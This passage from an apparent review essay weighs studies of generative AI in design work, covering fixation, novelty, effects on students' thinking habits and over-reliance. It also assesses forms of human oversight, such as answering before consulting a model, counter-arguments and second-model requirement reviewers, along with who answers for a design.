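The contrast between novices and experts is less clear for novelty than for time. AI increased the novelty gain by an estimated 0.62 points for the non-designers and 0.24 for the design majors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the professionals was 0.60, almost the same as for the non-designers, although the two experiments used different tasks. The lack of a significant gain for experts therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference to them.

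Hou and colleagues attribute the experts' slower work to "expertise fixation", meaning that they stick to familiar methods that clash with the way AI works. As evidence, they note that professionals who used AI during implementation made 16.3 revisions on average, compared with 13.0 for those without it. But experts may revise more because they notice more flaws in the AI's output, in which case the extra time would reflect good judgement.

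In a smaller comparison on product design, Chen, Song and colleagues asked 20 novice designers to design a baby chair and a set of musical bricks, with 20 minutes for each (*How generative AI supports human in conceptual design*, 2025). Five used GPT-3.5, five used Midjourney, five used both and five used neither. Professional designers gave the three AI-assisted groups average overall scores of 4.10 to 4.34 out of 7, compared with 3.59 for the unaided group. For novelty, the GPT-3.5 group scored 3.98 and the unaided group 3.20, but only the two groups with Midjourney had a statistically significant lead over the unaided group.

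The overall scores overstate the benefit of using AI. Each is a plain average of five ratings, including cost, where a higher rating meant a more expensive product. The AI-assisted designs therefore gained points for being expensive. If the cost rating is reversed so that cheaper products score higher, all three AI groups average 4.03 and the unaided group averages 3.78. This reduces the AI groups' lead from 0.5–0.75 points to 0.25, and each group had only five people.

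The interviews suggest that AI can also give designers more practice in judgement. Two of the unaided participants largely skipped selecting and evaluating ideas because they developed a single idea from the start. Of the 15 who used AI, 13 said people led this stage, and one recalled reviewing everything the tools produced and finding obvious flaws. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these judgements were good, and acknowledge that they may have overlooked fixation.

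The third favourable study, *Enhancing designer creativity through human–AI co-ideation* (Wang, Khinvasara and colleagues, 2025), used Co-Ideator, a customised version of GPT-4 that prompts designers to describe their experience of a product before discussing ideas. In the study, 48 master's students of industrial design had 30 minutes to propose at least four ideas for a bin, a recyclable blender or an alarm. Half used Co-Ideator and half worked alone.

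Three raters scored Co-Ideator users' ideas higher for novelty and quality than the other group's. The reported statistics imply that a randomly chosen idea from the Co-Ideator group would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time for novelty and 75% for quality, counting ties as half. "Quality" mostly meant how easily someone could build the idea. Variety didn't differ significantly, and the two groups produced 102 and 100 ideas.

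The test for novelty treated some 200 ideas as independent, although they came from 48 people and one person's ideas tend to be alike. Correcting for this could make the novelty result, which had a p-value of 0.04, non-significant. The result for quality is much stronger. But higher scores don't show that the students had better ideas of their own, because they could ask Co-Ideator for finished ideas, and one of the optional prompts they received asked for them.

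### Why the results differ

The type of tool can't fully explain the disagreement, because studies of image generators fall on both sides. Differences in what the researchers measured probably matter more. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features copied from a particular example, while Hou and colleagues asked experts how novel each design was. A rater could find a chatbot character novel for its unusual theme even if it had the same legs and ears as the example. The studies also defined originality differently. In the chatbot experiment, it depended on how many other participants had the same kind of idea. If a tool gives everyone the same clever idea, that score falls, but a rater who judges each design separately may still rate them all highly.

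The two tasks also differed in how much effort it took to express an idea. People without support sketched about five chatbot characters in 20 minutes, so AI could save them little time, and writing prompts left less time to draw. Unaided poster designers tried fewer than two ideas. An image generator could show them a finished-looking alternative in moments, and those who used one also spent longer on ideation. Designing a dart launcher could resemble either task. Sketching a slingshot takes a minute, but working out whether flywheels would grip a foam dart takes much longer, and a model would probably help more with that.

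Timing may explain some of the Delft results, since those students turned to ChatGPT only after using up their first three ideas. They also mostly asked for complete concepts, whereas Co-Ideator began by asking questions. But Wang and colleagues had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so their study can't show whether the questions affected the results. They also used a newer model than the Delft study did. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the same people the same task, change one factor at a time, and measure both copying and rated novelty.

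The three studies that tested a language model all used models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. A current model might suggest more varied principles, so designers would have less to copy from any single one. It might also produce concepts so complete that designers would see even less reason to develop their own.

### Does routine use weaken judgement?

People gain or lose skill over months and years, so even a clear finding about ideas produced in a 20-minute session would be weak evidence about skill. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked at habits instead of single tasks. They surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it in coursework, and three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically.

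Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported significantly weaker habits. Previous experience with AI or university study did not protect them. Students who enjoyed technology, took more risks and felt more confident with computers were more prone to this, although engineering courses tend to value those traits. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' habits, which in turn makes them rely more on AI.

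A survey taken at one moment can't show that AI use caused the weaker habits. Suppose 100 students like to work things out for themselves and 100 don't. AI changes none of them, but 30 of the first group and 70 of the second use it routinely. In a survey, 70% of routine users would dislike working things out, compared with 30% of the others, entirely because of who chose to use AI. A heavy workload could also produce such a difference, by leaving students with less time to reflect and more reason to ask a model.

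Choudhuri and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of relationships that the researchers specify beforehand. They specified that trust leads to use and that use leads to weaker habits. The strength of a relationship doesn't show which way it runs, and a model in which weaker habits lead to use could fit the same answers about as well. The students were also describing themselves, and one who had become more critical might judge her own thinking more harshly and report a weaker habit.

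Experiments that test students later, without AI, are more informative about learning. Choudhuri and colleagues describe one by Barcaui, in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on assessments weeks later. When students turn to AI may also matter. In an earlier study by Choudhuri and other colleagues, AI helped software engineering students when they had first tried on their own, but caused trouble when they used it before they understood the basics.

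The participants in these experiments were still learning. A student who lets a model choose every working principle may never learn to choose one. An engineer with 15 years' experience already has that ability, so any loss could be slower or smaller for her, but experiments on students can't show whether it is.

### What a study of engineers would have to measure

To find out whether using a model weakens engineers' skills, researchers could run a longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time. They would have to test the engineers before they start using the model. They would then assign access at random, or introduce the model in some teams a year before others, so that the comparison doesn't depend on who likes AI. All the engineers would take new versions of the same tests without a model, perhaps every six months for two years.

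The tests would have to measure generating ideas and judging them separately, because a model could affect the two differently. To test idea generation, researchers could ask engineers to sketch concepts for an unfamiliar brief, then count the working principles and the features copied from an example. To test judgment, they could ask engineers to rank concepts that have already been built and tested, or to look for known errors in a specification. The engineers should also state how sure they are of each answer, because one whose accuracy falls but whose confidence doesn't is a greater risk than one who knows she is out of practice.

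The comparison group matters because engineers also improve with experience. Suppose engineers with a model and engineers without one both find 60% of the errors at the start. After a year, those with the model find 58% and those without it find 66%. The estimated effect of the model is (58 − 60) − (66 − 60) = −8 percentage points. Without the comparison group, a study would detect only the 2-point decline and miss the 6 points of improvement that did not happen.

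Researchers would also have to record how the engineers used the model. One engineer might accept its first concept every time, while another generates her own ideas first and rejects most of the model's. Both would count as daily users, but the second might get more practice in judgement than she had before using the model. The records should include how many concepts each engineer produced unaided, how many suggestions she rejected and whether she gave a reason. A final test after several weeks without the model would show whether any lost skill returns quickly.

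Finally, the study would have to compare what engineers design with and without a model. An engineer's unaided judgement might decline slightly while the launchers she designs with a model have a longer range. Whether she is better off overall depends on how often she will have to work without the model or overrule it.

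## Which forms of human oversight help

The argument's fifth premise is that human oversight can prevent the harm. None of the experiments below compared practising engineers' work with and without a check while measuring both the errors the check caught and its drawbacks. Most tested one part of oversight, such as a pause or a question, on other people or other tasks.

### What a reviewer needs

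A reviewer needs competence, time, the authority to reject a proposal, and evidence that doesn't come from the model. A signature on a document doesn't show that the signer had any of these.

Suppose a toy company has a model write 120 requirements for a dart launcher and asks an engineer to sign them off. She knows springs well but not toy safety, so she can't tell whether the limit on the dart's energy is right. She has an hour, and checking one requirement properly takes five minutes, so she can check 12. If 12 of the 120 are wrong and she picks at random, she will find about one. When she doubts a figure, she asks the same model to justify it and gets a fluent explanation that repeats the original mistake. The sales team has already shown the concept to a customer, so rejecting the requirements would cause a delay that only her manager can approve.

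Having one of the four doesn't make up for lacking another. An expert with plenty of time still can't judge a temperature limit if nobody can say where it came from. The advertising designers Ogawa and colleagues interviewed were competent to doubt the AI's scores, but their employer's rules still required them to reach the threshold.

A design can also pass several reviews without anyone making the main decision, which is what it should do and for whom. *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a 2026 discussion paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew for Britain's Design Council, describes this happening when AI generates a design, a designer reviews it and a stakeholder approves it. In one of the paper's cases, a researcher with two decades of experience had analysed interviews for the redesign of a public service. The project's sponsor had already received an AI summary of the same interviews and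 asked why the two differed. The researcher's objections then sounded defensive, though he knew the subject far better. The team later had people finish their analysis before anyone saw the AI's.

### Do better models make oversight harder?

People may check less carefully as models improve, and the remaining errors may be harder to see. Some evidence supports the first claim. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose synthetic patients with help from a simulated AI. When doctors disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Ramalingam and colleagues cite a Harvard field experiment with more than 3,000 screening decisions on early-stage innovations, in which evaluators thought less critically about recommendations that were more fluent and better reasoned.

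But even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, fewer errors may get through:

errors left = outputs × error rate × share missed

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Model and reviewer | Outputs | Wrong | Caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, careful reviewer | 100 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Strong model, careless reviewer | 100 | 2% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Middling model, careful reviewer | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |

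The strong model with a careless reviewer leaves fewer errors than the weak model with a careful one. This would be true even without any review, because the strong model makes only two errors. But a model that makes five errors and has a careful reviewer leaves fewer than the strong model with a careless one. The strong model with a careful reviewer would do best, with 0.4 errors left.

The claim that better models make things worse is more plausible when the improvement is modest. If the error rate halves from 20% to 10% and the share of errors caught drops from 80% to 50%, five errors remain per 100 outputs instead of four. The doctors missed about three times as many of the AI's errors when their trust was high. If a better model raised trust by that much, its error rate would have to fall by about 70% before fewer errors got through. The number of outputs also matters. A team that trusts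 its model may ask for 400 outputs instead of 100. If 2% of those are wrong and the team catches 30% of the errors, 5.6 errors remain.

The formula also gives every error equal weight, whether it is a misspelt heading or a battery that catches fire. Suppose the weak model's four remaining errors are slips that cost $500 each to correct, or $2,000 in total, while the strong model's 1.4 remaining errors are plausible but wrong operating limits that cost $20,000 each, or $28,000 in total. With these error counts, the strong model is better only if its remaining errors cost, on average, less than about 2.9 times as much as the weak model's. Rarer errors aren't necessarily less costly, so a firm would have to record what its undetected errors cost.

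### Thinking first and consulting afterwards

Ramalingam and colleagues' first recommendation is that designers form and state their own judgement before they see the model's. They argue that once the model has given a fluent analysis, anyone who disagrees with it has to justify doing so. For the dart launcher, our designer might sketch three principles and estimate how far each would throw the dart before opening the chat window. She would also have a record of her original judgement, which she needs to tell whether the model's advice improved it.

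The paper argues for this order but doesn't test it. Its main example is Zaha Hadid Architects, which takes forward about 10% to 15% of the images its AI tools produce. That rate doesn't show whether the architects choose well, because picking one image in eight at random would produce the same rate. Its main experimental evidence is the study in which people sketched chatbot characters with Midjourney, and the researchers who ran it called the loss of originality negligible.

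Forming an answer before seeing advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Srinivasan and Thomason, all participants did this, and many still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have reduced these switches. The case for answering first is stronger when the aim is to build or keep skill, because designers who draft their own concepts before consulting the model get the practice whether its advice is good or bad.

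### Counter-arguments and pauses

An assistant could also argue against itself when the user seems too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this with the small language model Llama 3.1 8B and 60 members of the public, who answered two-option school science questions. They rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10 after every question. For half of the participants, the assistant added an argument for the other answer whenever trust was above 8, and an argument for its own answer whenever trust was below 5.

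When participants with high trust initially disagreed with the model and the model was wrong, they switched to its answer 56.4% of the time without the added arguments and 42.4% with them. When participants with low trust initially disagreed and the model was right, the share who failed to switch fell from 65.1% to 44.4% with the arguments. The arguments therefore reduced both kinds of error and did not just make people more sceptical or more compliant in general, though participants with high trust still often switched to wrong answers.

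The researchers also ran experiments with a simulated assistant. Counter-arguments helped less when participants saw one every time, possibly because they stopped reading closely. A forced ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, had little effect.

This method would be hard to use in an engineering tool. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which kept their trust tied to the assistant's record, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that most real settings lack such feedback. The method also required a measure of each person's trust in the assistant, and attempts to infer this from the interaction alone gave poor results. To find a counter-argument, the program asked Llama each question ten times and used an answer that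 disagreed with the majority. If all ten answers contained the same mistake, there was no counter-argument to show. Users would therefore get no warning from a model that always recommends 45 degrees for a foam dart.

### Assistants that ask questions

In *Con-Struct*, Vyas, Cheruku and Krishnamurthy (2025) built an assistant that prompts designers to explain their choices. The 24 participants, mostly students, designed a flat structure to carry a load, first as a cantilever beam and then as an L-shaped bracket. They had up to 14 minutes per task and tried to keep the material and the bending below set limits. A comparison group worked without AI. The other group received questions from GPT-4o, such as why a new joint had reduced the bending, and could ask it for advice.

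The assistant didn't improve the results. On the beam, one person without AI met both targets and nobody with it did. On the bracket, six people without AI and three with it met both targets. However, everyone with AI met at least one bracket target, while four people without it met neither. Participants then answered ten questions about which of two structures would bend less. The group without AI averaged 6.17 correct answers and the group with it averaged 5.92, where guessing would give about 5.

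On the beam task, participants with AI made 11 changes per minute of design time, compared with 14 for the others. They also used the reset button far less in the study. Vyas and colleagues interpret this as more deliberate design, which they see as a benefit. But the conversations took nearly four minutes of the beam task, and people with less time left have less reason to start again. Participants with AI did report wasting less mental effort on things unrelated to the task.

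The experiment can't show whether questions reduce over-reliance, because no group used an assistant that gave answers instead of asking questions. The questions also came with suggestions, some of which were bad. The program also gave GPT-4o a picture of the best structure an optimiser had found, which a designer choosing between concepts would never have.

### Tools that show trade-offs

In *FlexMind*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had more success with a tool that lists an idea's weaknesses and suggests ways around them. For example, a user considering a lemon spray for cleaning laundry can press one button to read that it might leave a sticky residue or damage the fabric, and another to get remedies. The tool displays the ideas, problems and remedies as a branching tree.

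Twenty design and engineering professionals spent 30 minutes with FlexMind on one problem and 30 minutes with ChatGPT on another. Both tools used the same model, o4-mini. The problems were how to wash clothes with less water and how to prevent accidents among people who text while walking. Specialists who didn't know which tool had produced an idea rated the FlexMind ideas 3.18 out of 5 for quality on average and the ChatGPT ideas 2.59. Seventeen of the 20 participants had a higher average with FlexMind.

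It is less clear whether thinking about trade-offs caused the improvement. Participants asked for trade-offs 5.6 times on average with FlexMind and 0.5 times with ChatGPT and web searches, but they added no more of their own with FlexMind (1.5, compared with 1.65). They also had far more solutions to choose from, seeing about 63 with FlexMind and 18 with ChatGPT. Ideas at the end of a longer chain of problems and remedies scored higher, but mostly in the ChatGPT sessions. Each extra step was associated with a gain of 0.59 points in those sessions, compared with only about 0.16 points in the FlexMind sessions, based on the researchers' statistical model.

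The tool is also limited as a form of oversight because the same model proposes the idea and lists its weaknesses, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both. A designer who reads several sensible objections may assume the list is complete. Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the ideas but didn't test whether participants would reject planted false trade-offs.

### Smaller tasks and outside checks

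After the dart-launcher hackathon, Ege and colleagues recommended using a model to generate ideas, keeping people in charge of key decisions, building in rounds of feedback, prompting the model to consider alternatives, and giving it small, specific tasks at the subsystem level. Each recommendation responds to a problem they saw, but the advice remains untested. Asking for alternatives, for example, might have kept ChatGPT from abandoning compressed air so early.

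Small tasks are attractive because a designer can check them one at a time. If a launcher depends on eight decisions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, all eight will be right only 66% of the time. A designer who asks for the trigger alone can build it and test it fifty times before anything else depends on it. Someone still has to check that the parts work together, because a good trigger and a good air tank can need different valves. Small tasks help least with choosing the working principle, the most important decision in conceptual design, because that choice determines what the subsystems are and so can't be made one subsystem at a time.

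A calculation, a simulation or a prototype can provide evidence from outside the model. Some calculations take less than a minute. For example, a reviewer who compared Claude's cost limit for one military vehicle with its limit for the whole fleet would see that at least one was wrong, without knowing anything about military prices.

In *Con-Struct*, both groups had a continuous check because they could see the calculated bending and material use as they edited. One participant followed the assistant's advice, looked at the result and replied, "Your suggestion for reducing material at 5 and 2 was wrong." But a participant without AI who met both targets said the task had needed little thought, since two bars on the screen showed whether each change had worked. A designer can learn from a check that something is wrong without learning why, and she may need the reason for her next design.

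A check can miss a model's error if it relies on the same assumptions as the model. If a model recommends a launch angle of 45 degrees and then writes a simulation that ignores air resistance, the simulation will confirm the recommendation. In the line-following robot study, a design that passes under one account of the battery would fail under the other. The designer should therefore supply the assumptions herself or look them up in a data sheet. A test shot doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about air, but it measures only distance, not whether the launcher is safe for a child. Simulator feedback improved the models' own designs in the benchmark tests, but those tests don't show how much the same checks improve a designer's decisions about which advice to accept.

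### Can a second model do the checking?

A second model could review the work inexpensively and without time pressure. In 2026, Shefa and colleagues tested models as reviewers of engineering requirements. Three people, two of them with decades of experience, first judged 13 requirements for a robotic manipulator on the International Space Station. They looked for seven kinds of defect, such as ambiguity or a mismatch with the users' need, and agreed on about 30 defects. Ten models then judged the same requirements 100 times each.

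In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 10 of the 30 defects and raised about 10 false alarms. It found 15 in its best run and 4 in its worst. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically found 14 (47%) but raised about 21 false alarms. The paper's abstract attributes the 47% detection rate to an Anthropic model, but the results attribute it to GPT-5. Opus 4.7 made the right judgement 74% of the time, the same score a reviewer would get by flagging nothing.

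The published false-alarm rate of 11% for Opus 4.7 is also slightly too low. The 117 judgements per run include 26 for the labels "no issues" and "unsure", which aren't kinds of defect and which the experts never used. Without those 26, the rate is about 15%.

The types of defect the model missed matter more than the averages. The reported rates imply that nine of the 13 requirements didn't match the need behind them, and Opus 4.7 never found more than one of the nine. Shefa and colleagues also stress that it always missed unnecessary requirements, though the rates imply there was only one. It did better with ambiguous wording, finding about half the defects. A reviewer can often spot vague wording from the sentence alone, but has to understand the mission to see that a clearly worded requirement specifies the wrong thing.

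The experts applied a strict standard, finding at least one defect in every requirement, even though developers had already used the wider set to produce solutions that NASA experts verified. The study didn't have an engineer review the same list alone for comparison. The prompts were simple, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures don't show how well a current model would do with careful instructions. Newer models weren't always better reviewers in this test. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the defects, while the older GPT-5 found 47%.

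Models did much better on a second set, which beginners had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the defects, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But a person would also find obvious defects most easily, which limits what the model adds.

The benefit of a second checker depends on how much its misses overlap with the first checker's. Suppose a designer faces 20 errors and misses 20% of them, so four remain. A model that misses 67% would reduce this to 2.7 if its misses were independent of hers, but would leave all four if it missed everything she missed. If she checked less carefully because the model had already been run, and missed 40%, 5.4 errors would remain even with independent misses. To avoid this, she could finish her own review before reading the model's flags. She would still have to deal with the false alarms, which made up about half of the flags from Opus 4.7.

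How much checking a model's work needs also seems to vary by task. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, asked GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to search developers' chat messages from the Rust programming language project for those related to the project's goals or to specific issues. The nine cases involved about 80,000 messages. When GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step, 91% of its five top-ranked messages per issue were relevant, compared with 73% for the broad goals. A reviewer checking those messages would therefore reject about one in 11 for an issue and more than one in four for a goal.

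Dąbrowski and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need more supervision than well-defined ones, but they inferred this from the models' performance and didn't measure supervision. They also had no complete list of the relevant messages, so they couldn't count what the models had missed. A designer who reviews only a model's output can miss omissions for the same reason. If a model lists ten requirements for a launcher, she can judge all ten and still not notice that it left out the child's safety.

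### Who answers for the design

People and firms remain responsible for a design even when a language model proposed the concept, because a model can't hold an engineering licence or pay damages. In many countries, a licensed engineer must sign or seal the design of a bridge or building and is responsible for it afterwards, whatever software helped to produce it. Most consumer products don't need such a signature, and the manufacturer is usually responsible for defects.

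Many practitioners seem to want humans to keep making professional decisions. Ramalingam and colleagues report a 2025 survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects in which more than nine in ten respondents rejected the idea that AI could substitute for professional decision-making. Nearly half feared that unqualified people would use it to produce unsafe or inadequate buildings. Yet almost 60% of practices already used AI, up from 41% a year earlier. Engineers may hold different views from these architects.

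Making a reviewer responsible gives her a reason to be careful but none of the four things she needs. If the toy company's engineer signs 120 requirements after reading them for an hour, her signature determines who is blamed if the limit on the dart's energy is wrong, but does little to make the limit right. To make the signature more useful, the firm has to let her refuse to sign without penalty and give her enough time to decide whether she should.

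Human oversight can also divide responsibility. The person who chose compressed air should answer for that choice, and the person who calculated the tank's strength for that calculation. For each major decision, a short record could state who made it, which alternatives they considered and what evidence they had apart from the model's answer. An entry containing only "recommended by the model" would show that nobody had yet made the decision.

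### When checking costs more than the model saves

The practical objection is that careful checking can take longer than doing the work unaided. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write 40 requirements alone, or one hour with a model. If she then spends 15 minutes checking each requirement, the checking takes ten hours and the whole task takes 11.

Some evidence suggests that oversight slows people down. Ramalingam and colleagues describe an interface design experiment that tried six ways to interrupt people's deference to AI. More than half the participants still followed wrong recommendations, and prompts to think critically made designers slower and less effective. In the Rust study, Dąbrowski and colleagues found that plausible links often needed checking against the surrounding discussion and the project's documentation.

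But the example leaves out the time a colleague would spend reviewing requirements written by hand. If that review takes five minutes per requirement, or three hours and 20 minutes in all, using the model adds six hours and 40 minutes of checking and saves nine hours of writing. The engineer then saves two hours and 20 minutes overall.

She also doesn't need to check every requirement equally. She could spend half an hour on each of the ten that would be hardest to reverse and four minutes on each of the other 30, or seven hours in total. In the aerospace programmes that Tan and colleagues studied, reworking a defective early activity took about 13 times the original effort. At that rate, a mistake in two hours of early work would take 26 hours to rework, so seven hours of checking would save time on average if it had at least a 27% chance of preventing one such mistake. The same effort isn't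 justified for a foam-dart launcher that a team can rebuild in an afternoon.

The objection will still hold for some tasks. If a designer can verify a model's choice of working principle only by repeating the whole comparison herself, asking the model to choose saves her no work. She would do better to make the comparison first and then ask the model what she has overlooked, because she can easily ignore a poor suggestion and a good one may save her hours.
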